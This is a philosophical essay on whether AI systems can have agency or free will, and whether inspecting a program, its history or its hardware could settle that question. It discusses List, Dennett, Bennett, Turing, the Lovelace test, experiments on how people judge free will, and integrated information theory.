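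Cappelen and Dever doubt that looking inside a system can reveal its thoughts at all. They imagine a speaker whose brain contains a complete set of grammatical rules, but who usually talks by adapting sentences she remembers. The rules only occasionally correct these shortcuts. A scan of her brain in mid-sentence would find the shortcuts and miss the rules, yet they think she is following the rules. So failing to find something doesn't prove that it is absent.

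Cappelen and Dever give successful inspections as little weight as failed ones. Researchers can work out which picture most strongly activates some part of an image-recognising network, and they may see a dog's snout in it, but the label "snout" comes from the researchers. Cappelen and Dever point out that if neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, that wouldn't show you were thinking about Argentina.

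The speaker example is a good reason to study how a system learned as well as what it does at a given moment, and the snout example is a good reason to distrust labels that rest on a resemblance. A label has better support from an intervention. If suppressing the labelled part of the network makes the network worse at recognising dogs but not cars, the label no longer depends only on what the picture looks like to a person. Cappelen and Dever allow that such findings, together with further philosophical argument, might support conclusions about thought.

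### Agents built on language models

List sets out criteria but does not claim that any current AI system has free will. Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, applied similar criteria in 2025 and concluded that some systems already meet them. He considered AI agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to act. These systems set their own goals, break them into plans and adjust their tactics as they go.

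Martela's two cases are Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an assassin drone he imagined with the abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. According to Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, he argues that the "best (and only viable)" way to explain what either of them does is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. By alternatives he means that internal mechanisms such as deliberation and foresight give the agent several real options, according to ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*. He doesn't mean that the agent escapes cause and effect.

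Martela says these agents have "functional" free will. He does not claim that they are conscious or that they have "physical" free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of cause and effect. List thinks the distinction is a mistake because it makes functional free will sound like a lesser kind. In his view, free will exists only at the level of agents, so the physical kind does not exist, even in people.

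Spitenik is fictional, so it can illustrate the conditions but is not evidence that any real machine meets them. Voyager is a better case, though "only viable" is a strong claim. In agents of this type, an ordinary program sends text to a language model and carries out the reply, so anyone with the logs can often read the current goal in plain English. This makes control unusually easy to test, since one can edit the goal and see whether the agent's behavior changes. The same design also suggests a rival explanation from the design stance, that a program repeatedly sends prompts to a text predictor and carries out its output. Deciding between this explanation and Martela's would require knowing what happens inside the language model, which Martela's method of observing the agent leaves open.

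### Agency relative to a level

Martela and List both look for the best explanation of a system. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, argue that asking whether something is an agent makes sense only after someone has fixed a level of abstraction. A level of abstraction is a set of observables, which are the features an observer chooses to record and the values each can take. A wine taster records colour and acidity, while a buyer records region and price. In one of their examples, a spectator at a chess game can see which column each piece is in but not which row. A rook that moves along its column seems to stay still, and captures seem to happen at random, although the players follow the usual rules.

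Floridi and Sanders define an agent as a system that responds to stimuli, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which it changes state. Software that learns appears to do all three to a user who sees only how it interacts with its surroundings. They argue that if she then sees the code, she finds that the software is simply following rules, so it no longer counts as adaptable or, therefore, as an agent.

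On this account, inspection can change the answer by changing the level at which the system is described, not by exposing an error at the old level. It is also not obvious that seeing the code must change the answer. Karpathy's 200 lines contain a fixed rule for adjusting the weights, and the adjusted weights change how the program responds to text. A reader who records only the code sees rules that never change, but one who also records the weights during training sees a system whose way of responding keeps changing.

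The conditions are also very easy to meet. Floridi and Sanders say that a swinging pendulum appears autonomous to an observer who ignores gravity and air resistance, becomes adaptive if she considers the air, and becomes interactive if she listens to its whistling. In a companion paper, *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they accept agents that have neither mental states nor free will. Agency in their sense therefore doesn't show that a system has goals or represents anything.

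### The chess computer

List's own conditions may also be too easy to meet. Shannon's chess program ranks its options and picks the best, which is how List says a choosing agent behaves. A chess computer from the 1950s would then seem to have free will, which List agrees is counterintuitive.

He replies that one can describe the same computer without mentioning choice, as a device that turns each position on the board into one particular next position. This description explains its behaviour equally well, so there is no need to treat it as an agent that makes choices. He says the same about the thermostat. In his view, one should attribute free will to a system only where treating it as a chooser clearly explains its behaviour better, as it often does with people.

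The rule that turns one position into the next is difficult to state. There are far too many positions to write out, and the short version of the rule, that the machine makes the move with the best score, puts the goal back into the description. List acknowledges this objection in a note. Dennett used the chess computer as a model case of an intentional system, so the two philosophers who have contributed most to this view disagree about its simplest example.

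List adds that an AI system could qualify if it were so complex that non-intentional explanations became "practically infeasible". But what is feasible depends on who is explaining the system and how far research has progressed. A language model might count as a free agent today and stop counting when researchers published a workable account of its circuits, although nothing in it had changed. People could also stop counting as free agents as neuroscience advanced. List can reply that only the evidence for agency would be lost, since he doesn't define agency by explanation. Even so, it would be odd if every advance in understanding how a system works counted against its being an agent.

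### Whether a mechanism would make agency vanish

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, has a better test, which he calls the unity condition. An intentional explanation is justified when it brings together episodes that otherwise have little in common. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. The same chemical triggers the same movement every time, so there is no reason to say the creature wants food.

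An animal may seek food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells. Each time, it does something likely to get it food, but no single stimulus or movement is common to all the episodes. A physiologist might fully explain each episode and still have no mechanical explanation that covers just that set. The animal's desire for food does cover it, and supports predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow".

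On Bennett's test, a mechanical explanation threatens agency only if it is simple enough to account for the whole pattern, so completeness alone is not enough. He quotes Dennett's concession that confirming "a much too simple mechanical explanation" does count against an explanation by beliefs and desires. The test also explains what the Martians would miss, without making agency depend on how clever the observer is.

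Bennett treats this as a matter of degree, and holds that the thermostat does not qualify even to the lowest degree because it has only one kind of input and one response. GPT-2 Small's apparent understanding of who received the milk does not qualify either, because a procedure that discards repeated names accounts for all the sentences in which the network had seemed to understand giving.

The chess program has a stronger claim to agency than List allows. The positions in which it can win a queen don't look alike, and neither do the moves that win it, but those moves all raise its score. Inspecting the program doesn't undermine the explanation that it chooses moves to raise its score, because its search is a mechanism for finding such moves. Anyone who accepts that its stored numbers represent the board has good reason to call it an agent, though an extremely narrow one. List says that judgements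 of free will may come in degrees, so he could attribute a very small degree of free will to the program instead of none.

If a researcher discovered that the booking assistant always takes the top entry on a sorted list, there would be no reason left to say that it was trying to save money. But if she found a single internal state that led it to compare routes, look for discounts and avoid the rush hour, she would have found the mechanism by which it tries to save money.

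## The view that a program only carries out its makers' instructions

A researcher might find one state inside the booking assistant that leads it to compare routes and look for discounts. A critic can accept this finding and still argue that the aim of saving money belongs to the people who made the assistant. The company wanted to sell a product that saves its customers money, and on this view the assistant is a complicated tool built for that purpose.

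If a program only carries out its makers' instructions, inspecting it can show that it has no agency or free will. Someone who reads Shannon's chess program finds that the queen is worth 9 and knows that Shannon chose that value. She can trace every other number and instruction to a person in the same way, which leaves nothing in the machine's play that the machine itself contributed. Nobody could do this with a child, because parents influence what a child wants but don't write it.

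### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She said it had no pretensions "to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that proposed the Turing test, Alan Turing listed her remark among the objections to thinking machines and answered it.

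Turing noted that Lovelace was describing one machine on the evidence she had, and that she left open whether another machine could do more. He also doubted that people are so different from machines, since someone who thinks her work is original can't be certain that it didn't grow out of what she was taught.

Turing's best-known reply is that machines often surprised him, because he predicted their behavior hastily and carelessly and got it wrong. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from his own mind and that the machine deserved no credit. He answered that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine. In his view, people think machines can't surprise us because they assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once.

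Shannon could have written every line of his program and still lost to it, which is a good answer to the claim that makers always know what their machine will do. But surprise is weak evidence that the machine has aims of its own, since the total of a shopping bill can surprise the person who adds it up. In *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, Robert Marks concedes that programs sometimes surprise him too. His test is whether the programmer can explain the result afterward.

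Turing's stronger reply was to suggest writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He taught one such machine a few things, but thought his method was too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. The teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it, whereas an ordinary programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing therefore found it strange to say that a learning machine could do only what we know how to order it to do.

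Turing also noticed an apparent paradox. If a machine's rules specify how it will react to whatever happens to it, how can learning change the rules? He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, and compared this to the United States Constitution, which sets out how Congress makes laws and can stay the same while the laws change. In a modern neural network, the training program is like the Constitution and the weights are like the laws, so the people who wrote the program did not write everything it produced.

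### The Lovelace test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), turned Lovelace's objection into a test that a machine could at least in principle pass. They thought the Turing test encouraged trickery, because the people who wrote programs for it knew that they were only trying to fool the judges. Their own test asks whether a machine has originated anything. To pass, it must produce something, such as a story or a piece of music, that meets three conditions:

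1. The output is not the result of a hardware fault.
2. The machine can repeat the process that led to it.
3. The machine's designers cannot explain how it produced the output.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci themselves built Brutus, a program that writes stories. They know how it puts a story together, so it fails the test however good the story is. Bringsjord told Vice that engineers "know exactly what to expect from their system", except perhaps for a small surprise.

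Bringsjord told Marks (Mind Matters, 2020) that the right sort of novel would get his attention. But he would first want to check that nobody had stored the novel in the machine, or passages from an author such as Proust in the hope that he wouldn't recognise them. This is a sensible precaution, and inspecting the program is a good way to take it. Inspection would expose Block's talking machine, for example, because the programmers wrote all its jokes.

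The third condition is a problem because it makes the result depend on what the designer knows. Suppose a designer cannot explain how her program wrote a story, so the program passes. If she works out the explanation a year later, the same program with the same story fails. List's suggestion that a system might qualify when other explanations of it are "practically infeasible" has the same odd consequence.

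The condition also means that inspection can only count against a machine, which fails if the inspector understands how it produced the story. If it passes, that is because she failed to understand something, and she can't point to anything inside it as the reason.

Whether a program passes this test depends largely on what "explain" means. An engineer with enough time can trace every multiplication and addition that led to a language model's output. If such a trace counts as an explanation, no program can pass, because anyone able to build the machine could eventually produce the trace. If an explanation has to be one a person can follow, language models pass far too easily, since one could pass by misspelling a name for reasons nobody can work out.

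Bringsjord and colleagues designed the Lovelace test to detect minds through creativity, but agency may require much less. A mouse looking for food pursues a goal without showing the creativity the test requires, so a machine could also fail the test and still be an agent.

### Intentions that come from outside

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, holds that an agent needs its own intention, an internal representation of its situation, a possible alternative to what it does, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. Rehak argues that AI systems don't meet this standard because their "intentions" come from outside and they behave deterministically. ChatGPT's answers do vary, but only because its developers deliberately built in random parameters, so the variation also results from their decisions.

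Rehak adds that manufacturers and operators adjust a system when it doesn't serve its purpose, as they would adjust any tool. The argument reflects a practical worry that talk of AI agents draws attention away from the companies and authorities that build, buy and use these systems. The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't require denying that the systems are agents. An owner is responsible when their dog bites someone, even though the dog has goals.

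Rehak sets a much higher standard for agency than the one used so far, and it includes conditions that many philosophers would attach to free will. An employee whose manager tells her to cut the travel budget has a goal that someone else set, but she still pursues it, perhaps with great ingenuity. Rehak could reply that she took on the goal for reasons of her own, such as her salary, and could have refused, whereas a program has no other aims to weigh against an instruction. If this difference is real, it is important, but it concerns self-determination, one of the two strands of free will, and not whether the employee or the program has agency.

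Rehak says that internal representations are "not present at all" in these systems. Researchers can check this claim by inspecting a system directly, and the Othello network's internal record of the board is evidence against it.

Learned weights make the rest of the argument harder to defend. Lovelace wrote that the machine can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. The makers of a language model know how to order a computer to adjust the model's weights, but they don't know how to write out the steps by which the finished model answers a question, which is why they need to train it.

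Rehak would answer that people design the training too. He describes the outcomes of all present AI systems as primarily the result of design decisions, "including random factors or errors". But if errors count as the makers' decisions, no behaviour could count against the view, because anything a system did that its makers didn't want would be treated as their error.

In Hubinger and colleagues' maze example, the makers want a network that looks for doors but get one that looks for red things. This is an error from the makers' point of view, but the network may be good at finding red things, by many different routes and in mazes it has never seen. Nobody gave it that aim, so it is hard to see whose instructions it is carrying out.

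The critics are still partly right about trained systems. If a company rewards a model for polite answers until it is reliably polite, the company is as responsible for the politeness as if an engineer had coded it directly. Some of a model's aims may therefore come from its makers while others don't. An inspector can't tell which are which from the weights alone. She would also need to know what the company was trying to achieve.

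### Whether a person is any different

Critics who say that a program only carries out its makers' instructions often add that it is only a mechanism. Dennett answers this second point by noting that people, too, are made of mindless cells.

The philosopher Eddy Nahmias (2015) makes a similar argument about free will. He describes lying awake, wondering how to begin an essay, while neurons were active in his brain. He says this activity explains why he imagined the various openings, why he wrote the words he did, and why he has free will. Roskies, in *Neuroscientific challenges to free will and responsibility*, likewise argues that learning how brains cause behaviour is no reason to give up the idea of free will, partly because the problems for our ordinary idea of freedom exist whether or not neuroscience advances. The same seems true of programs, since anyone who accepts that a computer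 runs on physical causes knows before inspecting it that some mechanism produces its output.

A critic can agree that people are mechanisms and still say that machines differ because they serve someone else's purpose. A company set up the booking assistant to sell tickets, while no engineer arranged a person's neurons to get something out of her.

If a system's agency depends on whether it had a maker with a purpose, inspection no longer supports the critic's case. Suppose that, by an extraordinary accident, a computer somewhere came to hold an exact copy of the assistant's weights. An inspector would find the same states with the same functions in both systems, although only one had a maker with a purpose. That difference is in the systems' histories, so examining the program could not reveal it. The argument seemed to rest on inspection only because everyone already knows who wrote the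 numbers in Shannon's case.

### How people judge a visible mechanism

Many people become less willing to say that a machine makes choices once they think about how it works. They may have noticed a good reason to deny that it chooses, or the description of its workings may have swayed them without providing one. Some experiments help distinguish these possibilities, but most concern free will, and they measure people's opinions, which may be wrong.

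Nahmias, Allen and Loveall asked students to imagine robots that look, talk and act just like humans and can be identified only by looking inside them, for example with an X-ray (*When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, in Feltz, Missal and Sims, eds., *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience*, 2020). They analyzed responses from 324 Georgia State University undergraduates, whom they had randomly assigned to three groups. One group read about robots that learn from experience, another about robots with everything they need already programmed in, and the third about humans.

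All three groups read about the same behaviour. For instance, Taylor yells when a car door closes on Taylor's hand, and Ryan stands in a shop holding two kinds of cereal before putting one back. The students then rated how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with statements such as that these beings have free will and that what they do is up to them.

The students attributed much less free will to the robots than to the humans, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (t(322) = −12.62, p < .001). The robots' ratings were close to the middle of the scale, so the students seem to have been unsure about them. Whether the robots learned or came fully programmed made no discernible difference, so Turing's distinction between a machine that follows its programmer's rules and one that learns new ones apparently didn't affect the answers. Nahmias and colleagues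 suggest that people may picture all robots as preprogrammed, and that a few sentences about learning are not enough to change that.

In a second experiment, with 278 students in the analysis, some read that the robots really feel pain and emotions, and others read that they only appear to. The students attributed slightly more free will to the conscious robots, by about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale, a result on the border of statistical significance (p = .05). They did not hold those robots more morally responsible. Further analysis indicated that belief in the robots' emotions accounted for the effect, while belief in sensations such as smell did not. Nahmias and colleagues think this is because a free agent has to care how its choices turn out. If so, people who rate robots low may be assuming that nothing inside a robot feels anything. That would give them a reason for their ratings,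 but whether free will requires feeling is disputed, and List thinks that agency does not require it.

An earlier experiment kept the beings the same and varied only how their decision-making was described. In *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, Nahmias (2006) asked students to imagine a planet called Erta, whose inhabitants look and behave much like us. In one version, Ertan neuroscientists have discovered that chemical reactions and neurological processes completely cause every decision, while in the other, Ertan psychologists have discovered that thoughts, desires and plans do. In both versions, these causes result from earlier events, including the Ertans' genes, so determinism holds.

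Only 4 of 22 students (18%) who read about the neurons said that Ertans can act of their own free will, compared with 18 of 25 (72%) who read about the thoughts and plans. Answers about credit and blame showed a similar gap, at 19% and 77%. The gap is large, though the groups were small.

Nahmias thinks that people who read the first version take it to mean that neurons alone, and not the Ertans' thoughts, cause what the Ertans do. He calls this "bypassing". He admits that another interpretation is possible, in which students who read the second version assumed, without saying so, that the Ertans were free to choose their thoughts.

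A later experiment supports his interpretation. Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, describe a woman called Jill who wears a brain scanner for a month. Neuroscientists use her brain activity to predict every decision she makes before she is aware of making it, including her votes in an election and her attempts to trick them by changing her mind at the last second. In the story, the neuroscientists can't alter anything in her brain, and all human mental activity is based entirely on brain activity.

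Of the 122 students in the analysis, 91% agreed that Jill voted for Governor of her own free will, and only 12% agreed that people would lack free will if such a scanner existed. The students were therefore willing to accept a complete physical basis for Jill's decisions when the story still described her as thinking and deciding. But people do not attribute free will in every story. Nahmias and Thompson cite a study by the philosopher Alfred Mele in which 73% of participants said that agents could have free will even if minds are just brains at work, but 79% denied free will to agents in a story about a drug that makes people compliant.

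People may be more generous to Jill than to a machine because they already believe that humans are free. Ladak, Loughnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* that we still know little about how people perceive minds in AI systems, and American students' opinions of imaginary robots are a limited guide.

Still, the worry about bypassing is sensible and gives an inspector something definite to check. A rule of always taking the top entry on a list would bypass the booking assistant's supposed aim of saving money, but a state that represents the price and guides the choice of train would not. If a report described this state only as a pattern of numbers, many readers would probably deny that the assistant was choosing anything, just as the students denied that the Ertans had free will when they read only about neurons.

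## The view that the deciding facts lie outside the program

Even if an inspector finds a state in the booking assistant that represents the price and guides the choice of train, several philosophers and scientists would say she still can't tell whether the assistant has free will, because two systems with exactly the same program could differ in that respect. They disagree about what the difference would be. Some look at how the system acquired its aims, and others at the physical machine that runs the program. Still others ask whether the system feels anything, or whether it keeps itself alive.

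### How an agent came by its aims

The idea that history matters draws on stories about people. In one by the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of careful reflection, that many other things matter more to her. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires psychologists to work out what drives Ann, and brainwashers who secretly give Beth the same values and remove every competing one. Beth now works as hard as Ann, loves it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous, or self-governing, and Beth is not, although they now match in every relevant psychological respect.

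If Mele is right, a perfect scan of both brains would not show which woman governs herself, because that depends on what the dean did.

Derk Pereboom, another philosopher, draws a more drastic conclusion from a series of such stories. In each one, a man called Plum commits a murder for selfish reasons that he has thought over and endorses. In the first, neuroscientists steer his reasoning as it happens. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, a strict upbringing had the same effect. In the last, Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Pereboom argues that Plum is not to blame in the first story and that no difference between one story and the next could make him to blame, so he is not to blame in the last story either.

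Mele wants to separate brainwashed people from people who grew up in the usual way, while Pereboom's argument treats them alike. An engineered robot resembles Plum, the man in one of Pereboom's examples whom neuroscientists programmed at the start of his life. If Pereboom is right, the robot lacks free will, but so does everyone else in a deterministic world.

Robert Kane holds that a free agent must be the ultimate source of her own aims. He thinks people can achieve this through what he calls self-forming actions, in which someone torn between two equally attractive courses makes an effort to decide, and nothing determines in advance which she will choose. These choices build the character from which she later acts. A goal that a developer wrote into a machine would not count as the machine's own in this sense, however cleverly the machine pursued it. To check whether an agent is the ultimate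 source of its aims, one would need to know its whole history.

List replies that no judge requires a defendant to have controlled everything that formed her character, because then nobody would ever be legally responsible. This is a good answer to anyone who demands complete control over what formed the agent, but it is less effective against Kane, who requires only that some of the agent's own choices helped to form her.

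### Engineered aims

Arguments that robots can't be responsible usually name something robots lack, such as emotions, and roboticists reply that they will build it into the next model. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) avoid this exchange by supposing, for the sake of argument, that a robot is conscious, has emotions, reflects critically on its values and adopts those that the best reasons support. They argue that it still would not be morally responsible, because engineers gave it these capacities, and engineering is closer to the dean's manipulation of Beth than to growing up. They returned to the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), concluding that a robot's history would deprive it of the autonomy that responsibility requires.

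The two cases differ in that a new robot, unlike Beth, has no values of its own for anyone to remove. Hakli and Mäkelä address this difference with another of Mele's examples, in which a devil creates an agent with values she can't shed. She had no earlier values to override, but Mele still regards her values as compelled. He calls a value compelled if the agent's psychology prevents her from bringing about conditions in which she could shed it. On his account, she does not hold such a value authentically unless she arranged the compulsion herself.

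Hakli and Mäkelä don't think learning helps. A robot that learns by trial and error needs a goal from the start, such as a reward function, which is a formula that scores its results. Without one it would do nothing and so learn nothing. Engineers supply the function, the robot can't get rid of it, and it guides whatever the robot learns. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast the robot with a soldier's son who absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing, he questions those values, gives up nearly all of them and becomes a peace activist.

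But people also start with aims they did not choose. A baby wants food and avoids pain before it can reflect on anything, and few adults could stop minding pain if they tried. Hakli and Mäkelä add that compulsion doesn't need a designer, so evolution could be a source of it in people.

They have a reason for not requiring a designer. De Marco and Cyr's *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* discusses the view that manipulated people lack responsibility because another agent manipulated them. The usual objection to that view is that a natural force could produce the same change. Beth would seem no more autonomous if a stroke had given her Ann's values.

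People escape this problem, if they do, because they can revise much of what they started with, as the mercenary did. Whether a robot could do the same depends on how it works now, so an inspector could investigate at least that half of Mele's condition. The answer may also vary between machines. The formula that scored a language model is in the training program, not in the finished model. The model may have picked up aims that differ from the formula's, like the maze-runner's preference for red things. It did not choose those aims, but the argument about a permanent reward function doesn't show that it cannot revise them.

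None of this counts against agency. Beth is clearly still an agent after the brainwashing, and Hakli and Mäkelä allow that robots can have beliefs and desires and act toward goals.

### Two networks with the same weights

Suppose two neural networks have identical weights. The first network started with random weights and acquired its present ones through training on a great deal of text. Technicians typed in the second network's weights one at a time. As with the accidental copy of the booking assistant, examining the networks would not show which was which, so an inspector would have to read the company's records.

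Hakli and Mäkelä's argument probably implies that neither network is autonomous, because the second closely resembles the devil's creature and people chose the scoring rule that shaped the first. Someone who sees training as a kind of upbringing might be more willing to call the first network autonomous, since its aims developed gradually in response to what it encountered. But training continues after a network has begun to represent things and perhaps to pursue goals. If a late round of training replaces an aim the network already had, that looks more like what happened to Beth than like an upbringing.

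Companies deploy a trained model by copying its file of weights onto many machines, and those copies never went through training. If each copy needs its own history, then even an ideal history for the original would not count for the chatbots that people actually talk to. The natural answer is that a copy inherits the history of its original. But then, if the technicians read their numbers off the first network, the second network is also a copy and has the same history as the first. The two histories differ only if the technicians arrived at the same billions of numbers independently. That coincidence is about as improbable as Block's accidental talking machine, and intuitions about it are about as trustworthy as intuitions about that machine.

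Structural accounts of free will imply the same verdict for both networks, because on these accounts only an agent's present organisation matters. On Frankfurt's account, the best known, Beth is as free as Ann because, unlike the unwilling addict, she approves of the desires she acts on. Frankfurt accepted that a person could be responsible for acting from a character that a manipulator had given her. Many people find that hard to believe about Beth, at least on the morning after the brainwashing, and this is the main objection to the account. The account appeals to an inspector because it gives her something to look for, namely a state that represents the system's own aims and supports or resists them.

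Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, goes further and argues that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, including historical ones. The theories differ in how tightly they restrict the designer. It seems more promising to read the historical view as a restriction of this kind than as a ban on engineering. If the problem with Beth's values is that she had no chance to accept or reject them, a designer could try to build a system that has that chance.

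### The machine that runs the program

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, implies that consciousness depends on hardware. Tononi starts from features he takes every experience to have, such as being a single whole. According to the theory, a physical system can account for these features only if its parts affect one another in certain ways.

If each of two switches copies the other's last position, cutting the wires between them changes how the pair behaves. If each copies only its own last position, the same cut changes nothing. The theory uses a quantity written φ (phi) to measure how much a system loses from the cut that damages it least. For the switches that copy only themselves, φ is zero, so they are two separate things. Under the theory, a set of parts forms a conscious whole only if its φ is higher than that of any overlapping set.

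Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022), in *Only what exists can cause*, apply the theory to free will. They hold that a person exercises free will only if she consciously imagines alternatives, weighs reasons, decides, and controls the action that follows. A driver on an empty road, absorbed in the music, is conscious but does not exercise free will until she wonders whether to turn off for a snack. Tononi and colleagues also argue that only a conscious whole exists for itself, and that only what exists for itself can properly cause anything. On this view, rocks, bodies and computers exist only relative to conscious observers.

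In an example from Tononi and colleagues, four logic gates, wired together in a certain way, form a single whole with φ above zero. A very small, simple computer of 117 gates, running the right program, does exactly what the four gates do, but φ for the whole computer is zero. Some of its parts, such as the memory registers and the clock, have a little φ of their own, which stays the same whatever the computer is simulating. They say that a larger computer would do no better. It follows that nobody could give an ordinary computer free will by writing a better program for it.

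However, *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) holds that an artificial brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its physical causal structure were similar enough to a natural brain's. The same network might therefore lack free will on a conventional computer but have it on a chip with a physical unit for every artificial neuron and a wire for every connection, provided it met the other requirements. Tononi and colleagues leave brain-like chips aside, so this is an implication of the theory rather than their own claim.

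An inspector would need the machine's wiring diagram and would need to know how each part would respond if she changed the others. A complete record of what the machine did would not be enough. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three devices, each built from three two-state units, that step through the same cycle of eight states and give the same outputs. Because their units are connected differently, the devices have different causal structures under the theory and are not equivalent in experience. Parts that do nothing also count, as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. A neuron that stays silent throughout a decision could still affect whether the decision was conscious.

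This view is more compatible with AI agency than with AI free will. Tononi and colleagues reserve the term "autonomous agent" for conscious wholes, but they accept that other levels of description are important for explanation. They could therefore agree with List that an assistant's goals best explain its bookings, while denying that it ever freely chose a train.

Functionalists reply that only a system's organisation matters, not what it is made of. If a computer reproduces all the relevant interactions in a brain, they see no reason to deny it the brain's consciousness. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, answer that a simulated star does not bend space-time around the computer, however detailed the simulation is. This comparison assumes that consciousness is like gravity. A computer that simulates an adding machine does add, so the objection fails if consciousness is more like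 arithmetic.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, defend a careful version of the functionalist reply. They concede that matching a brain's behaviour is not enough, since a lookup table could do that. The machine's internal parts must also respond to interference as the brain's do, and those parts must be real divisions in the machine, not labels an observer has applied. They argue that anyone who denies consciousness to such a machine must say what organisation it lacks.

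Integrated information theory does specify what is missing, namely the right causal connections between the physical gates. Kanai and Ma don't claim to refute every theory of this kind, and better AI systems won't settle the dispute. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that the outcome will depend on how well each theory explains human consciousness. Until then, a conclusion about free will based on φ is no more certain than the theory itself, and it also assumes that free will requires consciousness.

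### Consciousness and the power to revise a goal

Two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran defend that assumption in *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a critique of List. They distinguish three levels:

1. A system has functional autonomy if it pursues fixed ends flexibly, without a person directing it from moment to moment. Self-driving cars and language models doing routine tasks are examples.
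2. It has strong free will if it can also revise its ultimate goals in the light of its values.
3. It has moral responsibility if it is also sensitive to norms and can reflect on its reasons, so that praise and blame make sense.

They argue that List's three conditions describe only functional autonomy. A self-driving car, for example, can change its route but can't ask whether the journey is worth making. In their view, a system can revise an ultimate goal only if it cares about the values that conflict with that goal. They think caring requires phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system, and emotions such as guilt, pride and regret. They conclude that no current AI system has strong free will. Like Rehak, they worry that developers could escape blame, in this case by saying that the system made the decision.

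The critique is unfair to List in places. According to the critique, he confuses functional autonomy with the free will that grounds responsibility, but he says plainly that free will is not enough for moral responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thought. The critique presents his high-level descriptions as summaries with no causal force, although his control condition requires that an agent's intentions make the difference to what the agent does. It also relies on Nahmias's experiments, although feelings had little effect on how the students in those experiments rated robots.

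It is still worth asking whether a system can revise its goals, since this ability separates the repentant mercenary from a route planner. But the step from revision to feeling is weak, because a system might compare its goals with a standard, find that one falls short and drop it without feeling anything. The critics can say that this would not be real caring, but then they need to explain why free will requires caring in that sense and not just the ability to change course for good reasons.

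List distinguishes free will from consciousness. He treats free will as a capacity that can be described from the outside, and consciousness as what experience is like from the inside. He sees no contradiction in a being that chooses and controls its actions but feels nothing, or in one that has experiences but controls nothing. Humans have both, but he doesn't think the two must go together. Some philosophers believe that agency itself requires consciousness, in which case free will would too, but he prefers definitions that don't assume this from the start.

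An inspector who sided with the critics would therefore have to look for a mechanism that revises the system's ultimate goals, and try to trigger it. She would also have to find out whether the system feels anything, which would be much harder because there is no agreed test for that.

### Living things

Farnsworth (2017), in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, doubts that free will requires consciousness, but argues that it requires a self that does the determining, which robots lack. Such a self needs a boundary between what it controls and what others control. A Mars rover drives around on another planet, but people made its parts, assembled them and wrote its program, including its goal. Farnsworth thinks that the rover and its design team together seem to have such a boundary, but that the rover alone does not and is in this respect a tool, like a very sophisticated hammer.

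A bacterium does have such a boundary, because it is what biologists call a Kantian whole, after Immanuel Kant. *Is the emergence of life and of agency expected?* defines this as a thing whose parts exist for and by means of the whole. Farnsworth makes the idea precise with a chemical model, a set of molecules and reactions that meets two conditions. Each reaction must be sped up by a molecule in the set, and the reactions must build all the set's molecules from raw materials in the surroundings. Energy can also come from outside, but the set makes everything that organises the materials and energy.

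The other requirements concern computation. The agent needs a model of itself that predicts the result of each possible action, and a goal of its own for ranking those results. Farnsworth also counts levels of goal-setting. The system that steers a bacterium towards sugar has one level, while an agent that can also choose which goal to pursue has at least two. Farnsworth equates having the second level with deep free will and attributes it to most or all vertebrates. Present-day computers could do these calculations, but a robot fails to qualify because it did not build itself. An inspector should therefore check how the robot is built and repaired before reading its code.

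Farnsworth does not rule out that a synthetic robot could qualify. But even if a robot built and repaired itself, its engineers might have supplied the procedure for doing so. In a later paper, *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, Farnsworth observes that engineers may write such a procedure explicitly for an artificial system, whereas in nature it is embodied in a network that constructed itself. This makes the condition about life seem like another condition about a system's history.

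It also faces a similar difficulty, since organisms did not choose their highest goals either. As Farnsworth points out, choosing a goal for a purpose means relying on some higher goal, and the highest of all must come from chance, natural selection or design. So no agent, including a person, is free to choose all its goals. (This is a problem for the Tehran critique too, because the values that guide a change of "ultimate" goal would be the system's real ultimate goals.) If natural selection can supply a goal that counts as the organism's own, defenders of the view have to explain why an engineer can't do the same for a machine.

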